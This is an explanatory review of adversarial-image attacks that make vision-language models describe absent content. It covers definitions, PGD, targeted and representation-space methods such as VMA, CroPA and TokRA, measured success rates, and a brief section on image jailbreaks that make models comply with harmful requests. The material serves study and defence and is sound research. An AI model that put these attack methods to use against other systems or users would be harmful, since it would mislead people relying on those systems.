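# Hallucination induced by adversarial images in vision-language models: what it is and how it is measured

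## What counts as a hallucination induced by an adversarial image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and a question and answers in text. These models sometimes describe things that the image does not show, an error called hallucination. This happens with both ordinary photographs and ones that someone has altered on purpose. A small, computed change to the pixels, too faint for a person to notice, can lead a model to report an object that is not in the picture. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial image.

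Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) give a typical case in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*. They tested Qwen3-VL, an open-weight VLM, on a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps. The model had labelled this photograph "dog" when they sorted their photographs by subject. They then changed the pixels' colour values, each by at most 4 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest (1.6% of the range). On the changed photograph, the model named a cat as the main object and described a tabby cat lying on the stone steps. It answered yes to whether the image contained a cat and no to whether it contained a dog.

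### From pixels to words

A VLM consists of a vision encoder joined to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each, mixing in information from the other patches. A connector, often only a few layers deep, converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the format that the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL, each visual token covers a fixed block of 32 by 32 pixels, so the photographs Zhang and colleagues used came to roughly 500 blocks at most. Qwen3-VL passes four sets of these tokens to its language model, one at the input and three in the early layers, and the language model receives nothing else from the image.

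The language model then joins the visual tokens to the tokens of the question and produces the answer one token at a time. For an image x, a question q and an answer Y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(Y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer already produced. Every word therefore depends on the words before it as well as on the image. Once an answer contains "cat", the rest of it tends to be about a cat.

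A change in the pixels does not always pass through all of these stages and alter the model's answer. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) describes cases in which a perturbation corrupts the model's internal representation of the image but the answer stays the same. These cases are not hallucinations, because hallucination is a property of the text the model produces.

### Perturbations and attacks

The perturbation is the pattern of pixel changes an attacker adds to the original photograph, called the clean image. Attackers limit the perturbation with a budget, ε, which is the most any pixel value may change in either direction. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and each runs from 0 to 255, so researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 8/255, about 3% of the range, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. With 1/255, it can change by at most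 one step. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change every pixel by the full amount at once.

Many attacks find the perturbation by projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker defines a loss L, a number that shrinks as the model's output approaches what the attacker wants. Its gradient gives, for every pixel value, the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker moves each value a small step α in that direction, clips whatever has left the budget, and repeats:

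$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big)$$

Π denotes clipping. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD for at most 500 steps of half a brightness level each.

The loss function depends on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong content in advance. The loss may then be the negative log-probability of a chosen sentence, or the distance between the visual tokens of the attacked photograph (of a dog, say) and those of another picture (of a cat). An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer, for instance by pushing the encoder's output as far as possible from its output on the clean image. This objective doesn't require the model to invent an object, and the answer may instead become vague or leave things out. A successful untargeted attack is therefore weak evidence of hallucination until someone has read the answers.

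Attacks also differ in which model is used to compute the gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and computes gradients through it directly. This is impossible for a closed model such as GPT-4o, so the attacker computes the perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and tries it on the victim. This is called a transfer attack. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used several versions of CLIP as surrogates in *V-Attack*. CLIP is an open model trained to match images with captions, and many VLMs contain a similar encoder.

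Perturbation budgets from the two settings are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues computed their perturbations directly on the model they attacked, and did not require them to work on other models or survive compression or rescaling. They point out that their 4/255 budget excludes any extra perturbation needed to meet those requirements. It measures how small a change is enough under ideal conditions for the attacker.

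### Objects, attributes and relations

In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count false attributes and false relations between objects as hallucinations, along with false objects. In one example, they attacked a photograph of a man at breakfast and recorded the captions that LLaVA-1.5, another open VLM, gave during the attack. An early caption described a man at a dining table with a bowl of cereal in front of him. At step 10, the caption described him as "holding a bowl in his hand", which is a false relation. At step 18, it described the person at the table as a woman, which could count as a wrong attribute or a wrong object.

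*When Surfaces Lie* (2026) reports a plainer attribute error, caused by a manipulation that resembles wrinkles in the image. A model first answered correctly that a fighter jet's engines were not started, then claimed that they were when shown the altered image.

### A three-part definition

An answer contains an induced hallucination if the following holds for some piece of content in it:

1. The content is absent from the manipulated image, as a human viewer sees it.
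2. The model's answer asserts the content.
3. The model's answer to the same question about the clean image does not assert it.

The comparison with the clean image is needed because VLMs hallucinate so much without any attack. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 check captions sentence by sentence, and on clean images it marked between 53% and 63% of the sentences as hallucinated, depending on the model. False content in the caption of an attacked image is therefore weak evidence by itself that the attack caused it. For example, the breakfast caption already contained a "cup of cereal" at step 1, which the paper marks as hallucinated, and only the caption of the clean photograph could show whether the attack caused this error.

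Comparing a model's responses to the clean and attacked images gives clearer evidence with yes-or-no questions than with captions. If the model answers no to "Is there a cat?" on the clean image and yes on the attacked one, the answer has clearly changed. But a caption leaves out most of what a model would confirm if asked, so an object that appears only in the attacked image's caption may be one the model would have wrongly confirmed on the clean image too. Asking directly about the object on the clean image shows whether this is the case.

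Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, use a measure close to this definition. They identify objects that appear in the caption of the attacked image but not in the caption of the original. Such an object counts as hallucinated if a grounding detector, a separate vision model that searches an image for a named object, fails to find it in the attacked image. The detector replaces the human viewer, but the perturbation could in principle mislead it too.

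The definition applies to each claim rather than to the whole answer, because one answer can contain different kinds of error. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) perturbed a scan of a shipping bill at 16/255 and asked a small open model, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, about it. On the clean scan, the model identified a "Shipping Bill" from Zertron Corporation. On the perturbed scan, it described a bill payment receipt from "ZTEHAN CORPORATION" and listed payment details such as an account number, a bank name and a branch. The model misread the company name, mislabeled a real document as a receipt, and added the bank details.

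The attacker also doesn't need to have chosen the hallucinated content. In one of their video attacks, Zhang and colleagues altered a movie scene so that the model would treat it as a clip of someone peeling potatoes. When they asked for the main object or activity, the model answered "banana", which appears in neither video. This counts as an induced hallucination under this definition, even though the attack didn't produce the intended answer to that question.

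### Borderline cases

Researchers disagree on whether denying an object that is present counts as a hallucination. *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines object hallucination as either perceiving objects that do not exist or ignoring objects that do. Its procedure uses PGD to reverse a correct answer, so it can produce either error. One argument for this view is that "there is no dog" is a false statement about the image and misleads a user who relies on it. By the three-part definition, however, a denial is an omission, since it adds nothing to the scene.

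Experiments support distinguishing between erasing a real object and inventing an absent one. Zhang and colleagues adapted an existing method, PA-Attack, to push a photograph's encoder features towards those of a target image. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, Qwen3-VL denied the original object in 31% of 469 image pairs but named the target as the main object in fewer than 1%. Guesmi and Shafique designed an attack that hides a chosen object from the model while trying to keep the caption free of invented content. If an attack can cause erasure without invention, the rate of one is a poor guide to the rate of the other.

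Several "hallucination" results measure how often a model denies what is in the image. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested hallucination by forcing a single target response, "No, there is nothing in the image". That sentence is false of nearly any photograph, but it doesn't name an absent object. *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also counts a denial as a hallucination when testing the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack. It includes wrong general knowledge under hallucination too, such as the answer that Vint Cerf invented the World Wide Web, which is false but is not a claim about the image.

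Refusals and incoherent strings of words do not count as hallucinations, because neither makes a claim about what the image shows. Zhang and colleagues put incoherent output in a separate category, degeneration, and assign a sample to it if any of the model's responses fails a check of linguistic validity.

This exclusion applies only to incoherent answers, so a coherent description of a strange scene can still count as a hallucination. Liu and Lao give the example of an answer that changes from "a dog in a field" to "a collage of incoherent text fragments" to illustrate an attack that disturbs the answer without producing the attacker's chosen phrase. The second description is itself coherent, and it reports a collage where a viewer sees a dog. If the model gives that answer only on the attacked image, the answer meets all three conditions.

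**A wrong label for a real object** counts as a hallucination here, as with the dog that was labeled a cat. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that a VLM described a military tank as an ambulance. In an attack by Nie and colleagues that aimed to turn a banana into an apple, GPT-4o reported an apple next to an office telephone. One could object that these are ordinary misclassifications, which attacks on image classifiers have produced for years, because each image does contain a real object.

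A substitution, such as calling a dog an apple, fits the literal definition of an induced hallucination because the model reports an apple that no viewer finds in the picture and that it did not report on the clean image. Whatever the cause, the output also misleads its reader about what the image contains. In an insertion, by contrast, the model adds an object with no obvious counterpart in the scene, such as the guitar that *When Surfaces Lie* reports in the caption of a bus scene. It seems best to count both as induced hallucinations and to report them separately. A vaguer label, such as "animal" for the dog, is still true and does not count.

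If someone pastes a cat into a photograph and the model reports a cat, the model is right, so the definition refers to the manipulated image rather than the clean one. Typographic attacks overlay a wrong written label on a picture, such as the word "ambulance" across a tank. A model that reads out the word is correct, but it makes an error if it concludes that the vehicle is an ambulance.

Pixel noise can also add content that people can see. Nie and colleagues compared several attacks at an equal noise budget and found that some left visible artefacts, including giraffe-like textures on an elephant's skin. If a person can make out a giraffe pattern, a caption that mentions one is partly accurate. A small ε usually makes a change hard to see, but a person still has to check whether the content is visible.

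### Jailbreaks and misleading questions

The same optimisation can also produce a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce harmful content its safety training would normally make it refuse. In their jailbreak test for Attention Hijacking, Wang and colleagues paired each harmful instruction with a random image and optimised the image until the model began its reply by agreeing. Such an attack succeeds when the model complies, even if the reply contains no statement about the image, so jailbreak success rates don't measure hallucination. Liu and Lao distinguish their attack from a jailbreak by the user's role. In a jailbreak the prompt is a request for something forbidden, while in their setting the user asks an innocent question, such as what is written in a screenshot, and the attacker controls only the pixels.

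Manipulating the text is different from manipulating the image. A question can presuppose an absent object, and a model may accept the premise even when the image is clean. Attackers can also optimise the wording and leave the image fixed, as one variant of Attention Hijacking does. Papers use "adversarial" for both kinds of manipulation. POPE, a widely used hallucination test, uses unaltered images. Its "adversarial" questions ask about absent objects that often occur alongside the ones in the picture, as *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains.

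## How can a perturbed image make a model describe content an attacker chose?

In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss at one of two points in the model. In an output-space attack, the attacker writes a text and adjusts the pixels until the language model is likely to produce it. In a representation-space attack, the attacker picks a second image and adjusts the pixels until the encoder's output or the visual tokens resemble those of that image. Both methods can make a model describe something absent from the scene. They differ in how consistently the false content appears when the question changes, and in how much of the real scene the model still describes.

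### Raising the probability of a chosen text

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with 9 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a stranger's image could mislead an honest user. For a target caption ŷ with m tokens, their loss is

$$L_{\text{out}}(\delta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log P(\hat{y}_l \mid x+\delta,\ q,\ \hat{y}_{<l})$$

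where δ is the perturbation. At each step, the attacker gives the model the perturbed image and the prompt, followed by the target caption itself. The model computes a probability for every possible next token at each position, and the attacker notes the probability of the token that the target caption has there. The gradient runs back from these probabilities through the language model and the encoder to the pixels, and the attacker moves the pixels accordingly. If the attack works, the model eventually writes the caption without having it supplied.

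Schlarmann and Hein counted an attack as successful when the output contained the exact target caption. With 500 iterations, "Please reset your password" appeared for 52% of images at a perturbation size of 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. The longer caption "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" appeared for 4% at 1/255 and 84% at 4/255. Only the longer caption is a hallucination by the three-part definition, since a request to reset a password is not a claim about the picture.

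In a smaller test on 100 images at 1/255, targeted success also rose with more iterations, from 12% after 100 iterations to 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. A low success rate with small perturbations may therefore mean only that the attacker stopped early.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues targeted the same probability with their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA). They first tried plain PGD on LLaVA, with random pairs of prompts and images, and could not control the output precisely. They attribute this to small errors that build up along the chain of token probabilities and to the search getting stuck in poor solutions. PGD's clipping also makes the gradient change abruptly.

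VMA therefore changes the optimiser and removes the clipping. The new optimiser follows Adam, a standard method that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. These averages smooth the direction of movement and set a separate step size for each pixel value. In place of clipping, VMA writes the image as

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{low}} + \sigma(z)\,(x_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{low}})$$

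where $x_{\text{low}}$ and $x_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest values the budget allows for each pixel. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The attacker can then change z freely, and the image never leaves the budget.

Plain PGD doesn't fail on every VLM. Zhang and colleagues had some success with it when the target text was a single word, and Schlarmann and Hein succeeded with a variant that adapts its step size. The failure on LLaVA is probably due partly to the model and partly to the length of the target texts. Wang and colleagues report that VMA also works less well as the target text gets longer.

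Tests of VMA's control over the output used four open models and 500 combinations of prompt, image and target text. GPT-4o, used as a judge, accepted between 78% and 100% of the results, depending on the model and the prompt. In one clear case of induced hallucination, all four models captioned a perturbed photograph of pasta cooking on a stove with the attacker's exact words, "Friends gathered around a pizza ready to enjoy a meal together." On the clean photograph, they had mentioned only pasta, garlic, tomatoes and similar items.

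### VMA's hallucination test

VMA's main hallucination figures come from a different experiment. Wang and colleagues took 518 images from POPE, asked the model whether an object that was in each image was there, and counted a "no" as a hallucination. On clean images, the four models said no in 0.3% to 6.7% of cases. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the rate was at least 98.97% for every model, and larger budgets made little difference.

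The test shows that an attacker can make a model deny a visible train almost every time. These denials are omissions, so they don't show how often the model reports a train that isn't there.

Some of the denials also contain other false content. After denying the train, LLaVA described a truck driving down a dirt road, and Phi-3 described a car with a DJ booth on top. When asked about an airplane, Phi-3 denied it and reported a drone, while Qwen2-VL described an electronic display with abstract patterns. Other answers stopped after the denial. All the published examples open with nearly the same sentence, "No, there is no ... in the image", which suggests that the attacker chose this sentence and the model added the rest. The success rate counts denials the same way with or without added false content, so it doesn't measure how often the models added it.

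### Why output-space attacks weaken when the question changes

In an output-space attack, the attacker optimises the image for a question, q, which is part of the loss. A different question changes the text beside the visual tokens, which changes the probabilities of the next words. The loss does not reward a perturbation for working with other questions.

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, tested this kind of attack on OpenFlamingo with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The target text was the word "unknown", and only an exact match counted. When they optimised each image for one prompt and tested it on many, the model answered "unknown" in 22% of trials. The rate was 39% for questions about the specific image and 5% for caption requests.

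An obvious remedy is to add up the loss over several prompts:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i=1}^{k} L_{\text{out}}(\delta;\ q_i)$$

With ten prompts, success rose to 62%, and further prompts added little. Luo and colleagues then proposed the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), which also perturbs the vectors that represent the prompt. The attacker changes these vectors to make the target text less likely while changing the pixels to make it more likely, so the image has to produce the target text despite increasingly unfavourable prompts. After the optimisation, the attacker discards the changes to the prompt and keeps only the image. CroPA reached a success rate of 74% overall but only 34% for captions.

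Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, reproduced CroPA's advantage over the simpler methods. They also found that the attack needs a lot of computation, taking more than six hours on a large GPU for 50 images.

The answer "unknown" hides an image's content without adding any, so these figures are only indirect evidence about hallucination. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence by optimising photographs so that Qwen3-VL would give a chosen label, such as "cat", when asked about the main object. The attack did well on that question and on the closely related question of whether the image contained a cat. It failed when they asked for a one-sentence description, which should have had the cat as its main object. It also did poorly at making the model deny that the original object was present. The share of photographs that met all of their criteria stayed near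 24% as the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255.

An output-space attack that fails when the user switches tasks can still work when the user only rewords the question. The VMA image that made LLaVA credit Vint Cerf with inventing the World Wide Web also worked when Wang and colleagues asked who is known as the Web's father.

### Copying the features of another image

In a representation-space attack, the attacker chooses a target image and perturbs another image to bring its features closer to the target's. This requires no question or target text. The language model then receives visual tokens that resemble the target's, whatever the user asks.

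*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* uses a simple version, in which the loss is the mean squared difference between the encoder's outputs for the perturbed image and the target image. The gradient doesn't have to pass through the language model, which saves much of the computation because the encoder holds only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four models tested. The researchers paired 1,000 photographs at random, so an attack might have to make a model describe a photograph of a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the model's description matched the target image in 41% of cases for Granite-Vision but only 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision, where quadrupling the budget did not help.

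Islam, Jacob Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek on a Trip*, attacked Janus-Pro, an open VLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They averaged the encoder's vectors over all N patches of an image and matched only the average:

$$L_{\text{mean}}(x) = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i(x_{\text{target}}) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector for patch i. The attack stopped when the two averages were close enough or after 10,000 steps. On perturbed photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the judge marked 98.0% of answers to general open-ended questions as hallucinated, compared with 1.0% on the clean photographs. On synthetic images, the rate rose from 36.0% to 85.5%.

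The judge, a small Llama model, applied different rules to clean and attacked images. An answer about a clean image failed only if it contradicted the reference answer or made an impossible claim. An answer about an attacked image failed if it contained any element of the target image, even if it also described the original correctly. The 98% is therefore the share of answers in which the judge found at least some target content, and it does not measure how often the target replaced the original scene. The different rules also make the rise from 1% somewhat hard to interpret, though they are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

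Islam and colleagues did not limit how much a single pixel could change, and reported overall image similarity instead. Their average signal-to-noise ratio for the COCO photographs was 31.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 6.5 brightness levels per pixel value. A budget of 4/255 allows a change of at most 4 levels, so their rates are not comparable with results at that budget.

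Many different sets of vectors have the same mean, so individual patches can also differ even when their average matches. The answers on COCO resembled the reference answers for the original scene about as much as those for the target, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.42 and 0.45. ROUGE-L measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers about the clean images scored 0.68 for the original and 0.32 for the target.

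### Token-by-token alignment

Zhang and colleagues replaced the average with a comparison at every position. Their attack, TokRA (token-level representation alignment), starts by resizing the target image to the size of the source, the photograph under attack. Visual token number i then covers the same block of pixels in both. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between matching tokens:

$$L_{\text{align}}(x) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_s^{(i)}(x),\ f_s^{(i)}(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

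The vector $f_s^{(i)}(x)$ is the visual token at position i in set s, and S contains the four sets of tokens that Qwen3-VL passes to its language model. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The attacker runs 500 steps of Adam and uses a smooth function to keep the perturbation within budget, much as in VMA.

The TokRA evaluation used 469 pairs of COCO photographs covering 102 kinds of object. The strict criterion required the model to name the target as the main object, confirm that it was present and deny that the original object was present. The table also gives the share of pairs in which the model at least confirmed the target when asked.

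| Budget | Qwen3-VL, strict success | Qwen3-VL, target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL, strict success | Qwen2.5-VL, target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

At 4/255, the model confirmed an absent object in four out of five pairs, but the target fully replaced the original in fewer than two out of five. Results on the older Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different encoder, are close to those on Qwen3-VL.

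The optimisation did not converge within 500 steps on LLaVA-1.5, and the researchers report no success rate for that model. A single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored all the answers, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones. The similar figures for the two Qwen models give the method some support, but they are weak evidence about VLMs in general.

TokRA needed smaller changes to video than to photographs. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, it met the strict criterion in 35.9% of 128 video pairs, and the model confirmed the target in 70.3%. The same budget produced almost no strict successes on photographs. The videos came from a different dataset, so the medium may not be the only reason for the gap. The attack perturbs only the frames that the model samples, and works only if the model later samples those same frames.

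It isn't clear which part of TokRA makes it effective. Zhang and colleagues stress that it aligns every visual token the language model receives. Yet when they aligned only the three sets of tokens that enter in the language model's early layers, leaving out the set that enters at its input, strict success at 4/255 rose from 38% to 50%. Aligning only the input set gave 13%. The early-layer tokens seem to matter most in this model, and aligning the input set as well may leave less of the limited perturbation for them. Many VLMs have no early-layer tokens of this kind, which is another reason for caution about applying the Qwen3-VL results to them.

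### Installing false content and erasing true content

TokRA's strict criterion requires an attack to make the model both confirm the false object and deny the real one. Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the other. If the attack makes a model confirm a cat in an image of a dog, the model may still confirm the dog, because an image can contain both. And features can move away from those of a dog in many directions, but few are likely to lead to a cat.

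Experiments have shown that an attack can add the target content without suppressing the original, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues' output-space attack often added the target and left the original in place. Its loss contains only the target text, so it doesn't reward suppressing the original. Their adapted version of PA-Attack did the opposite on photographs, as the previous section described, and the gap between the two results was wider on video. At 16/255, the model denied the original content in 74% of videos but named the target as the main content in 4%.

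TokRA does better at both because moving a token towards the target's token also tends to move it away from the original. Even so, the false object usually appears before the real one disappears. At 4/255, 42% of the photographs were in a mixed state, where the model confirmed the target but either failed to name it as the main object or still acknowledged the original. With larger budgets, many of these became full replacements. The output-space attack left 44% in the mixed state at 4/255, but a larger budget did little to complete those replacements.

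Erasing also appears to be easier than making the model describe chosen content. In Schlarmann and Hein's test at 1/255, ten iterations of an untargeted attack roughly halved the captions' agreement with human ones, compared with a single iteration. After ten iterations of the targeted attack, no image produced the chosen caption. *Breaking the weakest link* found a similar gap at a budget of 0.05, with untargeted attacks succeeding in 93% to nearly 100% of cases and targeted attacks in 2% to 41%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because an untargeted attack succeeded if the judge found the new description different in meaning from the old one, which is much easier than matching a particular image.

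The original content can be harder to erase when the model sees more of it. Zhang and colleagues varied how many frames the model sampled from each five-second video clip. With perturbations of up to 2/255, their output-space attack made the model deny the original content in about half of the clips when the model sampled 4 frames, and in a fifth when it sampled 20. They suggest that each additional frame adds evidence of the original scene, which the attack has to override.

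*ADVEDM* (2025) uses separate attacks, with separate losses, to remove and add objects. The removal attack finds the patches whose features best match the name of the chosen object and moves those features towards the features of blank patches. The addition attack picks a background patch and moves its features towards those of a generated picture of the new object. It also increases the encoder's attention to that patch, because background patches usually receive little. Both attacks include a loss term to preserve the features of the rest of the image.

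Across five open VLMs, removal succeeded in 76.8% of cases on average and addition in 70.2%. The attacks preserved the other content at rates of 66.7% and 71.6%, respectively, compared with 11% to 19% for three older methods. The addition attack tries to cause what the previous section called an insertion. In V-Attack, Nie and colleagues seek similar local control by altering "value" features, the vectors that patches pass to one another in the encoder's attention layers. They report an average success rate 36% higher than that of the attacks they compared it with.

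The division between output-space and representation-space attacks isn't strict either. Mittal and colleagues generated a picture to match the target text, moved the encoder's features towards that picture, and used the result as the starting point for CroPA. They report that this substantially raised the success rate compared with a random start.

### Semantic fusion

When an attack adds new content without removing everything else, the model often describes one coherent scene that combines parts of the original and target images. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion. In the dog-to-cat example, the model described the tabby cat from the target photograph and the stone steps from the original. The attack met the strict criterion even though much of the described setting was in the original photograph.

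The same thing happened with video. The researchers perturbed a clip of a cat towards a clip of someone preparing sauce. The model described a person pouring and scraping a creamy substance in a kitchen, but in the background it also described a red-capped bottle and patterned tiles from the cat video. When they perturbed a different clip towards potato peeling, the model described someone peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but still mentioned the woman, the outdoor setting and the watermark from the original clip.

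Islam and colleagues published similar answers from Janus-Pro without using the term. They altered a photograph of a desk so that its features resembled those of a skiing scene, and the model described a computer monitor displaying a skier in mid-air. When they asked about office items on the desk, its answer was that there were none and that snow covered the desk. They also combined an image of a cake shaped like a roast turkey with one of a field of cows, and the model described a group of cows on a plate.

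Zhang and colleagues think that the language model reconciles conflicting visual signals into a plausible account, which would fit the way it builds each word on the earlier ones. But the blending could also happen before the language model. The perturbed visual tokens might already represent a cat on stone steps, leaving no conflict to resolve. The examples don't distinguish between these explanations, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often fusion occurs. They do count a mixed state, but they identify it from short answers about the two objects, so the count leaves out fused descriptions like the cat on the steps.

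Fusion makes the false parts of an answer harder to spot, because a reader who checks the steps, the tiles or the watermark will find them in the picture. It also means a failed attack can still mislead. The potato-peeling clip failed the strict criterion because the model answered "banana", but the model's detailed description still reported an activity that isn't in the original film.

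## Why do models invent content when the attacker chose none?

In the potato-peeling example, the false content came from a clip the attacker had picked. In an untargeted attack, the attacker picks no such clip, yet models still describe specific people and objects that aren't in the image.

Researchers have proposed two explanations, and both could be true. The first is that the attack corrupts or suppresses visual tokens, so the language model fills in whatever its training makes likely. The second involves attention sinks, which are tokens such as commas and full stops that receive a large share of the model's attention. The text generated after these tokens tends to match the image less closely.

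### Scrambling the visual tokens

An early attack on the visual tokens themselves is VT-Attack, which Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, designed to remove as much of the original image's content from them as possible. The attacker maximises a sum of three terms:

$$L = \sum_i D\big(v_i(x+\delta),\, v_i(x)\big) + \sum_i D\big(v_i(x+\delta),\, c_i\big) + \frac{1}{1+\cos\big(g(x+\delta),\, t\big)}$$

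Here $v_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch i and D measures the difference between two vectors. The first term moves every vector away from its clean value. That may not be enough, because vectors from the same object resemble one another, so one of them can move a long way and still be close to the others. The attacker therefore clusters the clean vectors, and the second term moves each vector away from $c_i$, the centre of its original cluster. Maximising the third term makes g, the encoder's summary vector for the whole image, less similar to t, which represents the image's caption.

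The researchers attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 1,000 steps per image, and tested eight VLMs. On LLaVA, the average CLIP score, which measures how well a caption matches its image, fell from 31.9 to 20.3. The drop shows that the captions became wrong, but not whether they invented something, left something out or made no sense.

The published examples include both invented content and nonsense. Of twelve LLaVA captions, six describe people, such as "a person holding a cellphone" for a dog and "two people are standing together" for a dessert. The clean caption mentioned a person for only one of those six photographs. The six sound like stock captions, as one would expect from a language model that gets little usable information from the image. One more caption describes a building with a clock, and another a cloth bag. The other four are strings of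 repeated words, such as "the question, the question", which don't count as hallucinations. The researchers chose the examples, so the proportions may not be typical.

Two other results fit the loss-of-evidence explanation. Different VLMs gave similar answers about a clean image but unrelated answers about its attacked version. If the encoder still found a clear meaning in the attacked image, the models should have agreed more. The models were also less certain of their words after the attack. LLaVA's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, rose from 1.7 to 4.5, and BLIP-2's from 2.4 to 3.0.

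A lack of visual evidence doesn't seem to fully explain the invented content. With an attacked image attached, LLaVA could no longer give a reasonable answer to "What is artificial intelligence?", which it should be able to answer without visual evidence. The corrupted tokens evidently disrupted the language model's handling of text as well. The researchers suggest that LLaVA is especially sensitive because its connector is a single linear layer.

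### Missing evidence and wrong evidence

"Loss of evidence" can mean that the visual tokens carry too little information or that they carry wrong information. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared the two by changing the visual tokens instead of the image's pixels. In their scenario, an attacker intercepts the tokens on their way from a user's device to a cloud server. In one test, they set a random 10% of the tokens to zero. In another, they reversed the sign of every number in 10% of the tokens, so that those vectors pointed in the opposite direction.

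Zeroing the tokens barely changed the accuracy of the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, but reversing them reduced it to almost zero. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 88.3% after zeroing and to 0.2% after reversal. On HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, it fell from 69.6% to 68.6% after zeroing and to 0.1% after reversal. Guessing would get about half of such questions right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which would be a breakdown rather than a hallucination.

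The effect varies a lot between models. Zeroing cut the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on MMBench from 79.9% to 24.7%, while the largest InternVL3.5 model lost less than one point under either manipulation. Manipulating a random 10% of tokens also leaves most of each object in place. Still, the results show that blank and misleading tokens can have very different effects, and VT-Attack's loss produces misleading ones.

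Some evidence suggests that wrong visual information also contributes to natural hallucination. Xu and colleagues mapped which image regions LLaVA-1.5 relied on for 500 hallucinated and 500 correct answers. The maps were slightly more concentrated (6.2% lower entropy) when the model wrongly reported an absent object than when it correctly answered no. Habit alone would not make an answer depend on a particular region, so the model may have mistaken something there for the object. The researchers also found that adding noise, lowering the resolution or using a weaker encoder reduced accuracy on POPE from 84% to between 74% and 82%, while a stronger encoder raised it to 86%.

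### Hiding an object without leaving a gap

Guesmi and Shafique argue that invention results from the gap that most methods of hiding an object leave in the representation, and not from hiding the object itself. The language model then generates content to account for that gap.

Their own object-hiding attack, background-consistent re-encoding (BCR), is designed to avoid leaving this gap. One loss term pushes the visual features inside a box around the object to have the same mean and spread as those outside it. Another pulls each feature inside the box towards a weighted average of background features. A third keeps the features outside the box close to their clean values, and a fourth keeps the pixel changes smooth. The attack applies the feature losses in four late layers of the encoder. If it works, the encoder's output for a person in front of a hedge should resemble its output for the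 hedge alone.

They compared BCR with three other methods:

- Masking removes the object's pixels.
- VIP (Visual Information Protection) suppresses the attention that the encoder gives to the object's patches and the information that those patches pass on.
- PRM (Patch Representation Misalignment) drives the features of the whole image away from their clean values.

The tests used three older VLMs, LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a set of COCO images. The budget was 0.2, or 51 of the 255 brightness levels, which is more than six times VT-Attack's. The table gives the results for InstructBLIP. "Invented" is the share of objects in the attacked caption that are new and that a grounding detector can't find in the image. These values need some caution, because in nearly every row of the published results, the value and a separate measure of how much of the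 clean caption survived add up to exactly 1.

| Method | ImageNet, object hidden | ImageNet, invented | COCO, object hidden | COCO, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 100% | 59% | 100% | 63% |
| PRM | 66% | 62% | 63% | 46% |
| VIP | 93% | 43% | 80% | 58% |
| BCR | 92% | 19% | 89% | 23% |

On ImageNet, VIP and BCR hid the object about equally often, but the invention rate was 43% with VIP and 19% with BCR. The other two models gave similar results. Since both attacks removed the object from the caption, the object's absence can't explain the difference.

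That doesn't show that the gap explains it, because the study infers the gap from how each attack works without measuring its size, and the attacks also differ in other ways.

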